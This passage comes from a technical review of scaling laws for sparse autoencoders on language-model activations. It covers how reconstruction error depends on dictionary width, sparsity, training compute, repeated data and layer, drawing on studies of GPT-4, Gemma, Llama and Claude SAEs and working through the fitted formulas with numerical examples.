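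"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" rescaled every activation vector to length one before training, so that tokens with unusually long vectors did not dominate the error. The text came in passages of only 64 tokens, which the paper lists as a limitation because they may be too short to bring out GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

For the width and sparsity law, Gao and colleagues trained each SAE until its error had practically stopped falling. The law therefore describes the lowest error their method can reach at a given width, however long training takes. (They fitted a separate law for the lowest error at a given training compute.) The best learning rate depends on width. The largest rate at which training still converged fell in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of latents, so a single rate for all widths would have put some SAEs at a disadvantage. In one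 sweep from 2,048 to 65,536 latents, training took between 0.6 and 7.9 billion tokens to converge, depending on the width and the learning rate.

The joint law was fitted to SAEs with roughly 10,000 to 100,000 latents and $k$ from 32 to 512. That series does not include their 16-million-latent SAE, which they trained on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations before running out of compute, short of convergence.

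### The law for width and sparsity

For GPT-4, the fitted law is

$$L(n,k)=\exp(\alpha+\beta_k\ln k+\beta_n\ln n+\gamma\ln k\,\ln n)+\exp(\zeta+\eta\ln k)$$

where $L$ is the FVU. The first exponential is the reducible part of the error and the second is the floor.

| Coefficient | Value | Role |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ | −0.50 | Overall size of the reducible part |
| $\beta_k$ | 0.26 | Effect of sparsity on its own |
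| $\beta_n$ | −0.017 | Effect of width on its own |
| $\gamma$ | −0.042 | Makes extra width more useful when more latents are active |
| $\zeta$ | −1.32 | Overall size of the floor |
| $\eta$ | −0.085 | Rate at which the floor drops as $k$ grows |

(This $\alpha$ is only a fitted constant. It has nothing to do with the data exponent $\alpha$ in the model of Michaud and colleagues.)

The formula is easier to read after some rearrangement. Two terms in the first exponential contain $\ln n$, and together they make $(\beta_n+\gamma\ln k)\ln n$. Since $\exp(c\ln n)=n^c$, the law becomes

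$$L(n,k)=A(k)\,n^{-a(k)}+B(k)$$

$$A(k)=0.607\,k^{0.26},\qquad a(k)=0.017+0.042\ln k,\qquad B(k)=0.267\,k^{-0.085}$$

Zaher and colleagues also use this form, which is the power law with a floor from the first section, except that the constant, the exponent and the floor all depend on sparsity.

The width exponent $a(k)$ is about 0.16 at $k=32$ and 0.22 at $k=128$. Nearly all of it comes from the interaction term, which contributes 0.146 at $k=32$, compared with 0.017 from width alone. An SAE that can use only a few latents per token therefore gains little from being wider.

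Although $\beta_k$ is positive, extra active latents reduce the error in any dictionary with more than about 490 latents, because $\gamma$ also multiplies $\ln k$. If we collect the terms in $\ln k$, the reducible part of the error varies as $k^{\,0.26-0.042\ln n}$. At a width of 32,768, the exponent is −0.18.

Take an SAE with 32,768 latents and $k=32$, so that $\ln n=10.397$ and $\ln k=3.466$. The exponent of the reducible part is

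$$-0.50+0.901-0.177-1.513=-1.289$$

which gives $e^{-1.289}=0.2755$. The exponent of the floor is $-1.32-0.295=-1.615$, which gives 0.1990. The predicted error is their sum, 0.4745. This SAE would leave about 47% of the variance in GPT-4's activations unexplained, and 42% of that error is floor. Rounding in the published coefficients could move the total by up to 0.014 in either direction.

Repeating the calculation for other values of $k$ at the same width gives:

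| $k$ | Width exponent | Floor | Error at $n=32{,}768$ | Share of error that is floor | Reduction from doubling $n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.163 | 0.199 | 0.474 | 42% | 6.2% |
| 64 | 0.192 | 0.188 | 0.431 | 43% | 7.0% |
| 128 | 0.221 | 0.177 | 0.393 | 45% | 7.8% |
| 256 | 0.250 | 0.167 | 0.358 | 47% | 8.5% |
| 512 | 0.279 | 0.157 | 0.326 | 48% | 9.1% |

Doubling $k$ reduces the error by about 9% at every step down the table. In most rows, doubling the width reduces the error by less, though doubling $k$ makes the dictionary less sparse.

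The floor also makes adding width an inefficient way to reduce error. If we extrapolate the law at $k=32$ to 16.8 million latents, 512 times the width in the example, the error falls only from 0.474 to 0.299, and the floor accounts for two-thirds of what remains. Halving the original error would take on the order of 100,000 times as many latents as in the example. Both extrapolations go far beyond the range of the fit, so they are implications of the formula rather than forecasts.

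Gao and colleagues had not initially expected to need the floor, $B$. Zaher and colleagues note that a simpler surface without it can be fitted when $B$ is small compared with $A\,n^{-a}$. In the worked example, $B$ is 72% of $A\,n^{-a}$, which is not small. A straight line fitted on log-log axes to GPT-4 dictionaries of about that width would give an exponent of 0.094 instead of 0.163.

### What changes the exponent

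Gao and colleagues found that, at $L_0=128$, error fell more steeply with width for TopK SAEs than for ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty. The exponent therefore depends partly on the sparsity rule, so we would learn little about transcoders from finding that an L1 transcoder has a lower exponent than a TopK SAE.

The L1 penalty shrinks activation strengths, but this explains only part of the gap between ReLU and TopK SAEs. Gao and colleagues took trained SAEs, fixed which latents were active on each token, and then chose the best possible strengths for them. The ReLU SAEs improved, and most of the corrections were increases, as we would expect if the penalty had shrunk the strengths. But they still did worse than the TopK SAEs. Dead latents can't explain the remaining gap, because the ReLU SAEs had about as few as the TopK ones, or fewer. It seems to come from ReLU SAEs activating a less useful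 set of latents.

An SAE's error also depends on the subject model. With $k$ fixed at 32, Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on models in the GPT-4 series whose pretraining compute ranged from roughly a millionth of GPT-4's up to GPT-4's own. Larger models needed more latents to reach the same error, and their exponents were worse, so the disadvantage grows as the dictionaries get wider. One possible reason is that a larger model represents more features on each token, so 32 latents capture a smaller share of them. The exponent for GPT-2 small is consistent with this trend. It is about 0.26, compared with the 0.163 that the joint law gives for GPT-4 at $k=32$, although the two models differ in more than size.

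A scaling exponent measured for SAEs on one language model is therefore a poor baseline for a transcoder or crosscoder trained on another. Even within one model family, a difference between an SAE on a large model and a transcoder on a small one could come from model size rather than the method.

The law also stops holding when $k$ is too large. In a space of $d$ dimensions, $d$ independent directions are enough to build any vector, so as $k$ approaches $d$ the reconstruction becomes trivial and width stops mattering. On GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, Gao and colleagues began to see this problem at $k=256$ and saw it clearly at $k=512$. The SAEs began to use many latents that were active on a large share of tokens, much as principal component analysis uses the few directions along which data varies most. These dense latents were noticeably harder to interpret. At $k=512$ the error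 was also far less sensitive to width than at smaller $k$, although the joint law predicts that sensitivity should increase with $k$. The GPT-4 fit includes $k=512$ too, but GPT-4's residual stream is presumably much wider, so 512 would be a small fraction of its dimensions.

### Fits on other data

In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained TopK SAEs on text embeddings, single vectors that each summarise a whole passage, instead of on the residual stream. They used an OpenAI model to embed the abstracts of 272,000 astrophysics papers and 153,000 computer science papers, and trained SAEs on each collection separately. They then fitted $L(n)=c\,n^{-a}$, with no floor, at each value of $k$ between 16 and 128. The exponent ranged from 0.12 to 0.18 and was slightly higher for computer science than for astrophysics. It rose with $k$,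 as it does for GPT-4. None of the SAEs had dead latents, so dead latents can't have bent these curves.

Because their fit has no floor, we can't compare 0.12 to 0.18 directly with $a(k)$. For a fairer comparison, we can use the GPT-4 law to calculate the error at the widths of O'Neill's narrowest and widest dictionaries (3,072 and 13,824 latents) and draw a straight line between the two points on log-log axes. Its slope is 0.09 at $k=16$ (a little below the range of the GPT-4 fit) and 0.14 at $k=128$. Over these widths, error thus falls somewhat faster for the embeddings than for GPT-4's activations, but the exponent increases with $k$ by about the same amount. The constant $c$ generally falls as $k$ grows, whereas $A(k)$ rises.

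O'Neill and colleagues describe their power laws as precise, with $R^2$ above 0.93, but their widths span a factor of only 4.5, too narrow a range to show whether the error has a floor.

The closest thing to a repetition on an open language model comes from Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained TopK SAEs with about 16,000, 32,000 and 65,000 latents on the residual stream at the second layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. Their main interest was in how well a trained SAE works when one keeps only its $g$ most important latents, so they extended the joint law with two terms for $g$:

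$$L=\exp(-3.60+0.69\ln k+0.19\ln n+0.08\ln g+0.02\ln k\ln n-0.10\ln k\ln g)+\exp(-2.13-0.13\ln k)$$

The fit has an $R^2$ of 0.978 on log-log axes. The positive coefficient of $\ln n$ does not contradict the GPT-4 result, because here it measures the effect of a wider SAE when the number of latents kept stays the same. Keeping 16,000 latents out of 65,000 discards more than keeping 16,000 out of 32,000, and Peter and Søgaard found that the 32,000-latent dictionary reconstructed better after the cut. They attribute this to feature splitting, in which several latents in a wide SAE together represent what a single latent represents in a narrow one, so each is less important.

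When $g=n$, the dictionary keeps all its latents, and the terms in $\ln n$ combine to give the ordinary width exponent, $0.08\ln k-0.27$. This is 0.06 at $k=64$ and 0.23 at $k=512$, though rounding in the coefficients could shift these values by 0.05 to 0.07. The exponent again rises with $k$, but starts lower than for GPT-4.

| Activations | Sparsity rule | $k$ | Widths | Width exponent | Floor in the fit |
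|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, residual stream, one layer | TopK | 32–512 | About 10,000–100,000 | 0.16–0.28 | Yes |
| Text embeddings of paper abstracts | TopK | 16–128 | 3,072–13,824 | 0.12–0.18 | No |
| Gemma 2 2B, residual stream, second layer | TopK | 64–512 | 16,384–65,536 | 0.06–0.23 | Yes |

The Gemma result deserves less weight than its $R^2$ suggests. The formula has eight coefficients but was fitted to SAEs of only three widths. Peter and Søgaard also trained their SAEs on 50 million tokens, less than a tenth of the shortest run in the OpenAI sweep described above. If their widest SAE was the furthest from convergence, the fit would understate how much width helps.

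Peter and Søgaard also ranked the latents of three SAEs by mean squared activation and found that it falls roughly as a power of the rank, with exponents between 1.03 and 1.27. In the simple model of Michaud and colleagues, extended to features of different strengths, mean squared activation is the weight of a feature, and the width exponent should be this power minus one, or between 0.03 and 0.27. That range contains all the exponents in the table for Gemma, which is encouraging, but it is too wide for this to be much of a test. The power law also holds only for latents of middling rank. Mean squared activation falls faster among the rarest latents, which best indicate what further latents would add.

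*Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024) uses a more artificial setting, training SAEs on the internal representations of small language models trained on text generated by formal grammars. It too formulates a scaling law between reconstruction loss and width. It also reports that the SAEs' performance is highly sensitive to inductive biases, the assumptions built into a training method, which is consistent with the difference between TopK and ReLU.

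### Does a lower error mean a better dictionary?

A critic of these laws could object that error is the wrong thing to measure. An infinitely wide SAE with $k=1$, an example Gao and colleagues raise, has no error but reveals no structure.

With only one active latent per activation ($k=1$), an SAE could in principle bring its error arbitrarily close to zero, but it would need too many latents to train in practice. If activations were spread over all directions in $d$ dimensions, halving the angle between each activation and its nearest latent would take $2^{d-1}$ times as many latents. For small angles, the squared error is proportional to the square of the angle, so it would fall as $n^{-2/(d-1)}$, where $n$ is the number of latents. With 768 dimensions, the exponent has a magnitude of 0.0026, and halving the error would take about $10^{115}$ times as many latents. The GPT-4 scaling law,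 extended to $k=1$, levels off at an error of 0.267 rather than zero.

Gao and colleagues note that a wider dictionary has a looser information bottleneck, which makes a low error easier to achieve. Specifying which 32 latents are active takes about 362 bits in a dictionary of 32,768 latents and about 650 bits in one of 16.8 million. Some of the improvement with width may come from these extra bits rather than from better features.

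In the model of Michaud and colleagues, an SAE can reduce its error by adding latents while discovering few new features. As before, $\alpha$ sets how fast features become rarer, and $\beta$ sets how fast extra latents reduce the error on a feature that varies along a curve or surface. Total error is lowest when each feature gets a number of latents proportional to its frequency raised to the power $1/(1+\beta)$. If $\beta<\alpha$, common features take most of the latents, and the number of features that get at least one grows only as $n^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$.

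With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.16$, for example, a dictionary 1,000 times as wide would have a third of the error but would cover only 55 times as many features. The error would follow a clean power law in width with an exponent of 0.16, about the same as for GPT-4's SAEs at $k=32$. We can't tell from a scaling plot alone whether GPT-4's SAEs behave like this.

The reply of Gao and colleagues is to measure the quality of their dictionaries in other ways. They report that four kinds of measure generally improve with width:

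- **Effect on the model's predictions.** They replace an activation with its reconstruction and see how much worse the language model becomes. At fixed sparsity, the damage follows a clean power law in reconstruction error.
- **Known features.** For 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as recognising a language or a sentiment, they check how well the best single latent does.
- **Simple explanations.** An automatic method tries to describe when each latent activates, using short patterns of tokens.
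- **Narrow effects.** They switch off one latent at a time and count how widely the model's next-token scores change. In GPT-2 small, the effect reaches the equivalent of 10–14% of the vocabulary, compared with 60% for a single coordinate of the residual stream.

Increasing the number of active latents helps the SAE recover known features and makes its latents' effects narrower, up to a point, but it makes token patterns worse as explanations of the latents. At $k=512$ on GPT-2 small, where the scaling law also breaks down, the first two measures get worse again.

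These measures address the $k=1$ objection, since a structureless dictionary should do badly on several of them. But they also show that SAEs still miss a lot. With the 16-million-latent SAE in place, GPT-4 predicts text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its pretraining compute. The same SAE scores 98.2% on an older measure, which compares the increase in loss with the increase from setting the activation to zero. Gao and colleagues also report that many of their latents, especially in GPT-4, still respond to too many unrelated things.

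In some cases, SAEs with lower error have latents that are harder to interpret. O'Neill and colleagues had one language model write a label for each latent and another use the label to predict when the latent would activate. The predictions were better for narrower and sparser dictionaries, probably because their features are coarser and easier to label. But width and $k$ increase together across the three dictionaries they focused on, so it's unclear which of the two is responsible.

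Peter and Søgaard compared ordinary SAEs with Matryoshka SAEs, which learn to reconstruct activations from their first 16,000 latents alone, from their first 32,000, and from all of them. When both kinds kept only part of their latents, the Matryoshka SAEs had lower error, but their latents were harder for a language model to explain. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, some latents that closely tracked a feature of the input had no causal effect on the model's computation.

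## How does an SAE's error depend on training compute and data?

The law for width and sparsity describes dictionaries trained until their error stops falling. At large widths, researchers often don't have enough compute to train that long, as OpenAI found with its 16-million-latent SAE. They have to split limited compute between a wider dictionary and a longer run, and a scaling law for compute gives the lowest error achievable with each compute budget.

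### What training costs

An SAE with $n$ latents, trained on activations of $d$ numbers, has an encoder and a decoder matrix with $nd$ weights each. Multiplying a vector by either matrix takes about $2nd$ arithmetic operations (FLOPs), one multiplication and one addition per weight. Training needs six calculations of this size for every token: a forward pass through each matrix, and two gradient calculations for each matrix on the way back. If $T$ is the number of tokens in the whole run, which is the number of steps times the batch size, the compute is

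$$C \approx 12\,n\,d\,T$$

With $d$ and the batch size fixed, compute is therefore proportional to width times steps. The factor of 12 depends on the software. Gao and colleagues wrote code that skips the inactive latents, which leaves the encoder's forward pass as the only full-sized multiplication and cuts training compute by up to a factor of six. The proportionality depends on the architecture. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) splits the dictionary into 8 or 64 groups of latents, called experts, and sends each activation to only one of them. On GPT-2 small with $k=32$, these SAEs often matched the error of ordinary TopK SAEs with about a tenth of the compute, but did slightly worse at equal width.

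At a fixed budget, doubling the width means halving the number of steps. A narrow dictionary has too few latents to benefit from a long run, and a very wide one runs out of budget before it has learned much, so the lowest error lies somewhere between them. The compute-optimal frontier is the curve through these lowest points over all budgets. To see what determines its slope, suppose that limited width and limited training each add a term to the error, on top of a floor $B$:

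$$L = A\,n^{-a} + G\,T^{-b} + B$$

Minimizing this while holding $nT$ constant gives

$$n \propto C^{\,b/(a+b)}, \qquad T \propto C^{\,a/(a+b)}, \qquad L - B \propto C^{-ab/(a+b)}$$

The compute exponent is smaller than both $a$ and $b$. If both are 0.2, for instance, it is 0.1. A compute exponent therefore can't be used as a width exponent. As compute increases, the best width grows faster than the best training length only if $b$ is larger than $a$, meaning that error falls more steeply with training than with width.

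### Anthropic's frontier

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of research notes, includes an early study of this kind. Its SAEs were trained on the residual stream after the third layer of a four-layer transformer. The researchers varied the SAEs' width and the number of training steps and held the other settings constant. They tracked the training loss, the squared error plus 5 times the L1 penalty.

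Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used the same approach on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. Along the frontier, the loss fell approximately as a power law in compute. The best width and the best number of steps also grew approximately as power laws. Width grew somewhat faster, which would mean $b$ is larger than $a$ in the formula above, though they note that this may change at higher budgets. This sweep used a single learning rate. In a later sweep over learning rates, the best rate fell roughly as a power law in compute, and they extrapolated that trend to their larger runs. The text gives no exponents for any of these trends, and some plots omit units because the model is proprietary.

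*Scaling Monosemanticity* used the analysis to choose the number of training steps for an SAE with 33.5 million latents, and also trained SAEs with 1 million and 4.2 million. All three explained at least 65% of the variance with fewer than 300 active latents per token. The share of dead latents was about 2% in the smallest SAE, 35% in the next and 65% in the largest. That leaves roughly 1.0, 2.7 and 11.7 million live latents, so a 32-fold increase in width produced only about 11 times as many live latents. Anthropic had reported fewer than 1% dead latents with its April setup.

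The loss in these studies combines reconstruction error with a sparsity penalty, so its exponent is not the exponent for reconstruction error alone. On log-log axes, the slope of the loss is the average of the slopes of its two parts, weighted by their size. For example, if squared error made up 40% of the loss and fell with an exponent of 0.10, while the penalty made up 60% and fell with an exponent of 0.04, the loss would fall with an exponent of 0.064.

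The number of active latents (L0) also changes along the frontier. Anthropic mentions cases in which training for twice as long with half as many latents changed the squared error and the L1 term by less than 1% but cut L0 by 30%. The two runs use the same compute and have nearly the same training loss, but at equal L0 the longer run would probably have clearly lower error. Under the GPT-4 law for width and sparsity, using 30% fewer active latents would normally raise the error by about 5%, which is most of the reduction from doubling the width at $k=32$. A frontier drawn at fixed sparsity might therefore have longer optimal training than this one.

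Anthropic's researchers found qualitatively similar trends when they changed the weight on the penalty or replaced L1 with L0. This makes it more likely that a power law in compute is real, but it doesn't determine the exponent. Losses computed with different weights are also not comparable. In one of their small models, raising the weight from 2 to 10 cut L0 from 82 to 9 and raised the FVU from 0.10 to 0.25.

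### The compute law for GPT-4

TopK removes the penalty, so Gao and colleagues could fit a compute law to reconstruction error alone. For GPT-4 it is

$$L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084}$$

where $L$ is the FVU and $C$ is the SAE's training compute as a fraction of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4. The plotted budgets run from about a billionth of that compute to a hundred-thousandth.

At a budget of $C = 10^{-8}$, the reducible part of the error is $0.056 \times C^{-0.084} = 0.263$, and the total is 0.353. With 100 times as much compute, the reducible part falls to 0.179 and the total falls 24%, to 0.269. Halving the total error from 0.353 would take about 0.6% of GPT-4's pretraining compute, which is more than half a million times the smaller budget and far beyond the range of the data.

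The compute law is roughly consistent with the joint law for width and sparsity over the range the experiments covered. Gao and colleagues found that the tokens needed for convergence grow as about $n^{0.65}$ for GPT-4, so the compute needed grows as about $n^{1.65}$. At 32,768 latents, the joint law has a local slope in width of 0.094 for $k=32$ and 0.121 for $k=128$. Dividing by 1.65 gives slopes in compute of 0.057 and 0.074. The compute law's local slope falls from 0.063 to 0.056 between the two budgets above.

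The two laws give different floors. A dictionary on the compute frontier has at least as much error as it would at convergence, so even with unlimited compute the frontier can't drop below the floor for converged SAEs. That floor ranges from 0.157 at $k = 512$ to 0.199 at $k = 32$, but the compute law levels off at 0.09. Unless the SAEs on the frontier used a much larger $k$, at least one of these extrapolations must be wrong. This is a further reason not to treat a fitted floor as a measured limit.

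Batch size and gradient clipping, which limits the size of each update, substantially affected the compute frontier but had little effect on the error at convergence. The best learning rate for the frontier was about four times the best for convergence. Gao and colleagues also report that their smallest dictionaries did not follow the trend. In the text-embedding experiments of O'Neill and colleagues, reconstruction error also follows a power law in training FLOPs at each value of $k$, so the form is not specific to GPT-4.

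Gao and colleagues call the frontier "arguably unprincipled for autoencoder training". A language model is trained for its predictions, so it makes sense to choose whatever size predicts best, but an SAE is trained for its latents, and reconstruction is only a means of finding them. They also object that errors at different widths are not directly comparable, because a wider dictionary has a looser bottleneck. That concern applies to any scaling law for width, but such a law at least shows the width, whereas $L(C)$ shows only the compute budget.

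### How long until the error stops falling

The number of tokens an SAE needs to converge grows with its width $n$, as about $n^{0.6}$ for GPT-2 small and $n^{0.65}$ for GPT-4. A GPT-4 SAE that is ten times as wide would need about 4.5 times as many tokens and about 45 times as much compute. Gao and colleagues caution that the individual fits are noisy, especially for GPT-4, because they tried only a coarse set of learning rates and convergence time depends on the learning rate.

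They also argue that this pattern must eventually break. With $k$ fixed, each latent has an average of $kT/n$ active tokens to learn from. If $T$ grows only as $n^{0.65}$, that number shrinks as $n^{-0.35}$. A dictionary 1,000 times as wide would give each latent 9% as many active tokens, and in the limit a latent would have nothing to learn from. (They note one exception: with their method of initialization, an infinitely wide TopK SAE is already optimal before training. But this effect sets in too slowly with width to matter much at realistic sizes.)

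### Fresh data and repeated data

The token counts so far don't distinguish new tokens from repeated ones. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2026) separates the two by storing a buffer of $U$ unique activations and replaying it until the SAE has seen $T$ activations in total. Replay trains the SAE further on features that the buffer contains, but it can't supply features that the buffer lacks. If activations were independent, a feature present on one token in 10 million would have a 37% chance of being missing from a buffer of 10 million activations, and a 2% chance of being missing from a buffer of 40 million. Real activations from the same text are correlated, so the paper uses this argument only as motivation.

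Their main experiment used layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, and BatchTopK SAEs with an average of 32 active latents. They trained four widths from 16,000 to 128,000 latents on totals of 128 million, 640 million and 1.28 billion activations. For each combination they tried eight buffers, from one containing only fresh data to one that the SAE replayed 128 times, for a total of 96 runs.

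Small buffers increased the error considerably. With 32,000 latents and a total of 128 million, a buffer of 1 million gave an FVU of 0.413, compared with 0.339 for fresh data throughout. But the benefit of more unique data soon levelled off. For each width at the largest total, the table gives the smallest buffer whose FVU was within 0.005 of the best.

| Width | Buffer needed | Times replayed | Best FVU |
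|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 20 million | 64 | 0.347 |
| 32,000 | 40 million | 32 | 0.319 |
| 64,000 | 80 million | 16 | 0.297 |
| 128,000 | 160 million | 8 | 0.280 |

The buffer grows in proportion to width. In every row, each latent is active on about 40,000 distinct activations on average. Proportional growth is what we would expect if each latent needed a certain number of different examples, and it is steeper than the growth of total tokens in Gao's convergence experiments. The buffer sizes are only accurate to a factor of two, because each buffer tested was twice the size of the one before.

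To describe all 96 runs with one formula, Koriagin and colleagues adapt a law for language models trained on limited text. With $R = T/U - 1$ repeats, the buffer is worth as much as

$$T_{\text{eff}} = U\left[1 + R^*\left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right)\right]$$

fresh activations. After $R^*$ repeats, a further pass is worth 37% of a pass over new data, and however long the training, the buffer is never worth more than $1+R^*$ times its size. They state the law in terms of explained variance, which is one minus the FVU. Rewritten for FVU, it is

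$$L = 0.240 + 0.328\,n^{-0.486} + 0.440\,T_{\text{eff}}^{-0.477}, \qquad R^* = 103.3\,n^{-0.526}$$

These coefficients match the measured errors when $n$ is in thousands of latents and $T_{\text{eff}}$ is in millions of activations. $R^*$ then falls from 24 repeats for the narrowest dictionary to 8 for the widest, so wide dictionaries gain less from replay. A version with the same $R^*$ for every width fitted clearly worse, even after correcting for its having one parameter fewer.

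Take 32,000 latents and a total of 640 million, for which $R^*$ is 16.7:

| Buffer | Times replayed | Worth in fresh activations | Predicted FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 640 million | 1 | 640 million | 0.321 |
| 40 million | 16 | 436 million | 0.325 |
| 20 million | 32 | 302 million | 0.330 |
| 5 million | 128 | 88 million | 0.353 |

The second row has a third less effective data, but its error is only 0.004 higher. In practice this saves a lot of storage. Storing all 1.28 billion activations takes 9.54 TiB, while the buffer for the narrowest dictionary takes 153 GiB. Koriagin and colleagues report needing 8 to 64 times less storage across their whole grid.

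The saving in compute is smaller. Running Llama up to layer 15 takes roughly 8 billion operations per token, compared with about 1.6 billion to train an SAE with 32,000 latents on it. According to a formula in the paper, replaying a buffer of 40 million activations 16 times would therefore cut total compute by a factor of four or five. The paper reports no running times. For SAEs of this size, $12ndT$ omits most of the compute because it doesn't count running the subject model.

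### How far the data law reaches

The fitted law differs from the measured FVU by an average of 0.005 over the 96 runs. When Koriagin and colleagues fitted it to only the smallest and largest totals, it predicted FVU at the middle total to within 0.003 on average. When they fitted it to only the three narrower dictionaries, it predicted the widest dictionary's FVU well at the largest total but less accurately at the smaller totals, where that dictionary was still undertrained.

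Replay also levelled off similarly at layers 5 and 25 of Llama, in three Qwen3 models with TopK SAEs, and with TopK and JumpReLU SAEs on Llama. With 640 million total activations and 32,000 latents, the required buffer was 40 million activations for all three sparsity rules. It was also 40 million for Python code, but 80 million for mathematical text. These checks all used a single width, so they can't show whether the width exponent carries over. The main grid used one run per setting and one sparsity level. Halving the tolerance of 0.005 doubled the required buffer for three of the four widths at 640 million total activations.

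The law has the same form as the formula behind the frontier, so with fresh data it implies one. These five combinations all cost the same:

| Width | Fresh activations | Predicted FVU |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 1,280 million | 0.340 |
| 32,000 | 640 million | 0.321 |
| 64,000 | 320 million | 0.312 |
| 128,000 | 160 million | 0.310 |
| 256,000 | 80 million | 0.317 |

The best choice is near 100,000 latents and 200 million activations. As the budget grows, the best width grows as $C^{0.495}$ and the best number of activations as $C^{0.505}$, an almost even split, whereas Templeton and colleagues found that width should grow faster. This frontier is uncertain because the last row lies outside the range of the experiments and because the law overstates the value of width in short runs. With 128 million fresh activations, the predicted reduction in FVU from going from 16,000 to 128,000 latents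 was 0.054, but the actual reduction was 0.034. Some of that shortfall may come from using one learning rate for all widths, since Gao and colleagues found that wider SAEs need lower rates.

The Llama law's width exponent of 0.486 is three times the 0.163 that the GPT-4 law gives for the same $k$, but the errors fall at nearly the same rate. From 16,000 to 128,000 latents, the best FVU on Llama falls from 0.347 to 0.280, a slope of 0.10 on log-log axes, and the GPT-4 law gives a slope of 0.09 over the same widths. The exponents differ because the fitted floor of 0.240 on Llama makes up 69% to 86% of the error, so the remainder has to shrink quickly to match the data. An eightfold range of widths is too narrow to determine both the floor and the exponent. A transcoder with a fitted exponent of 0.3 would scale worse than SAEs by the Llama law and better by the GPT-4 law, so grade (b), which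 requires similar exponents and floors, is hard to test by comparing published coefficients.

### Enough data for what?

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) independently tested four types of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, Pythia 160M and Qwen3 8B. It compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million activations with SAEs trained on 500 million. Each SAE saw each activation only once, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the data's variety from the effect of the number of activations seen.

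By their measure of reconstruction, SAEs trained on only 5 million activations came close to those trained on the full 500 million, and SAEs trained on 25 million were usually very close. But the measure's baseline, setting the activation to zero, is lenient. The same baseline gave OpenAI's largest SAE a high score even though it damaged GPT-4's predictions. In Koriagin's FVU results, small samples worsen reconstruction more.

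The choice of activations mattered as well as the number. Choosing activations that were far apart gave worse reconstruction than choosing at random, but in 79% of comparisons it gave latents that a language model could explain better. A scaling law for data fitted to randomly chosen text may not hold for a curated sample.

The features took much longer to stabilize. Ghosh and colleagues matched each latent to its closest counterpart in the reference SAE trained on 500 million activations, using both encoder and decoder directions. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the share of close matches was 2% after 5 million activations and 29% after 50 million. More data may never bring that share to 100%, because earlier work they cite found that SAEs trained on the same data from different random initializations learn substantially different features.

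## Why do the exponent and the floor differ between layers?

Every law described so far comes from one layer of one model, or from one collection of text embeddings. To judge whether another kind of dictionary scales differently, we need to know how much the exponent and the floor vary between layers when the method stays the same. If SAE exponents alone vary widely, we learn little about transcoders from one whose exponent falls within the SAE range.

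Zaher and colleagues measured the spread in Gemma 2 2B (26 layers) and Gemma 2 9B (42 layers). They used existing SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU SAEs that covers the residual stream at every layer, with 312 SAEs for the smaller model and 532 for the larger one.

### A separate law for each layer

Gemma Scope offers two widths at every layer, and at most layers it offers no others. These are about 16,000 and 65,000 latents for the 2B model, and 16,000 and 128,000 for the 9B model. Each width comes in several versions with different numbers of active latents (L0). Zaher and colleagues interpolated between these versions to estimate the error at matching L0, and fitted the GPT-4 law for width and sparsity, without its floor, separately at each layer. With two widths, the resulting exponent is essentially the slope of a line between two points. They mostly report it at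 an L0 of 50.

In both models, the exponent is high near the input, falls to a low in the middle layers, peaks about five-sixths of the way through and falls again at the end. Across three layers of the 2B model, it ranges from 0.12 to 0.23. Doubling the width therefore cuts the error by 8% at one layer and 15% at another, even with the same subject model, training recipe and number of active latents. A difference of 0.1 in the exponent between an SAE at one layer and a transcoder at another could come from the choice of layer alone.

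At the late peak the exponent is about 0.15, close to the 0.181 that the GPT-4 law gives for 50 active latents at the same relative depth. Zaher and colleagues think this suggests a similarity between architectures, though they note that it rests on one layer. The two exponents are also not directly comparable, because the GPT-4 fit includes a floor and theirs does not. If we use the GPT-4 law to compute the error at the two Gemma widths and draw a straight line between them, the slope is about 0.10. Compared this way, the error falls faster for Gemma, as we might expect for a smaller model.

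The wide SAEs in Gemma Scope probably needed longer training. SAEs with up to 16,000 latents saw 4 billion tokens, and those with 32,000 to 524,000 latents saw 8 billion. Gao and colleagues found that for GPT-4 the tokens needed grow as $n^{0.65}$, where $n$ is the number of latents. By that rule, an SAE with 128,000 latents should have seen about 15 billion tokens if 4 billion was right for one with 16,000. Training the wide SAEs too briefly lowers the measured exponents. It affects comparisons between layers less, because all layers had the same schedule, unless some layers take longer to learn. At the first two layers of the 9B model, the wider SAE had a higher error than the narrower one at 50 active latents, which is inconsistent with every version of the law.

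### Predicting the exponent from the shape of the activations

An activation in Gemma 2 2B contains 2,304 numbers, but the activations that occur in practice lie near a surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions. Zaher and colleagues proposed that the shape of this surface determines how well an SAE scales, and they tested two main properties.

The intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which one can move from a point while staying on the surface. It is two for the surface of a ball, even though the ball is three-dimensional. They estimated it by comparing the distances from each activation to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. For evenly scattered points in $d$ dimensions, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first with probability $2^{-d}$, so this happens half the time on a line and about one time in a thousand in ten dimensions.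 At six layers they studied more closely, the estimates ranged from about 15 to 26.

Curvature measures how quickly the surface bends away from a flat patch. It was estimated by fitting a flat patch to the 30 nearest neighbours of a point, then to the 200 nearest, and recording how much the share of variance missed by the patch increased. On a flat surface, the larger patch fits as well as the smaller one. Two further measures, the rate at which the patch tilts from point to point and the unevenness of the intrinsic dimension, added little because all four measures rise and fall together.

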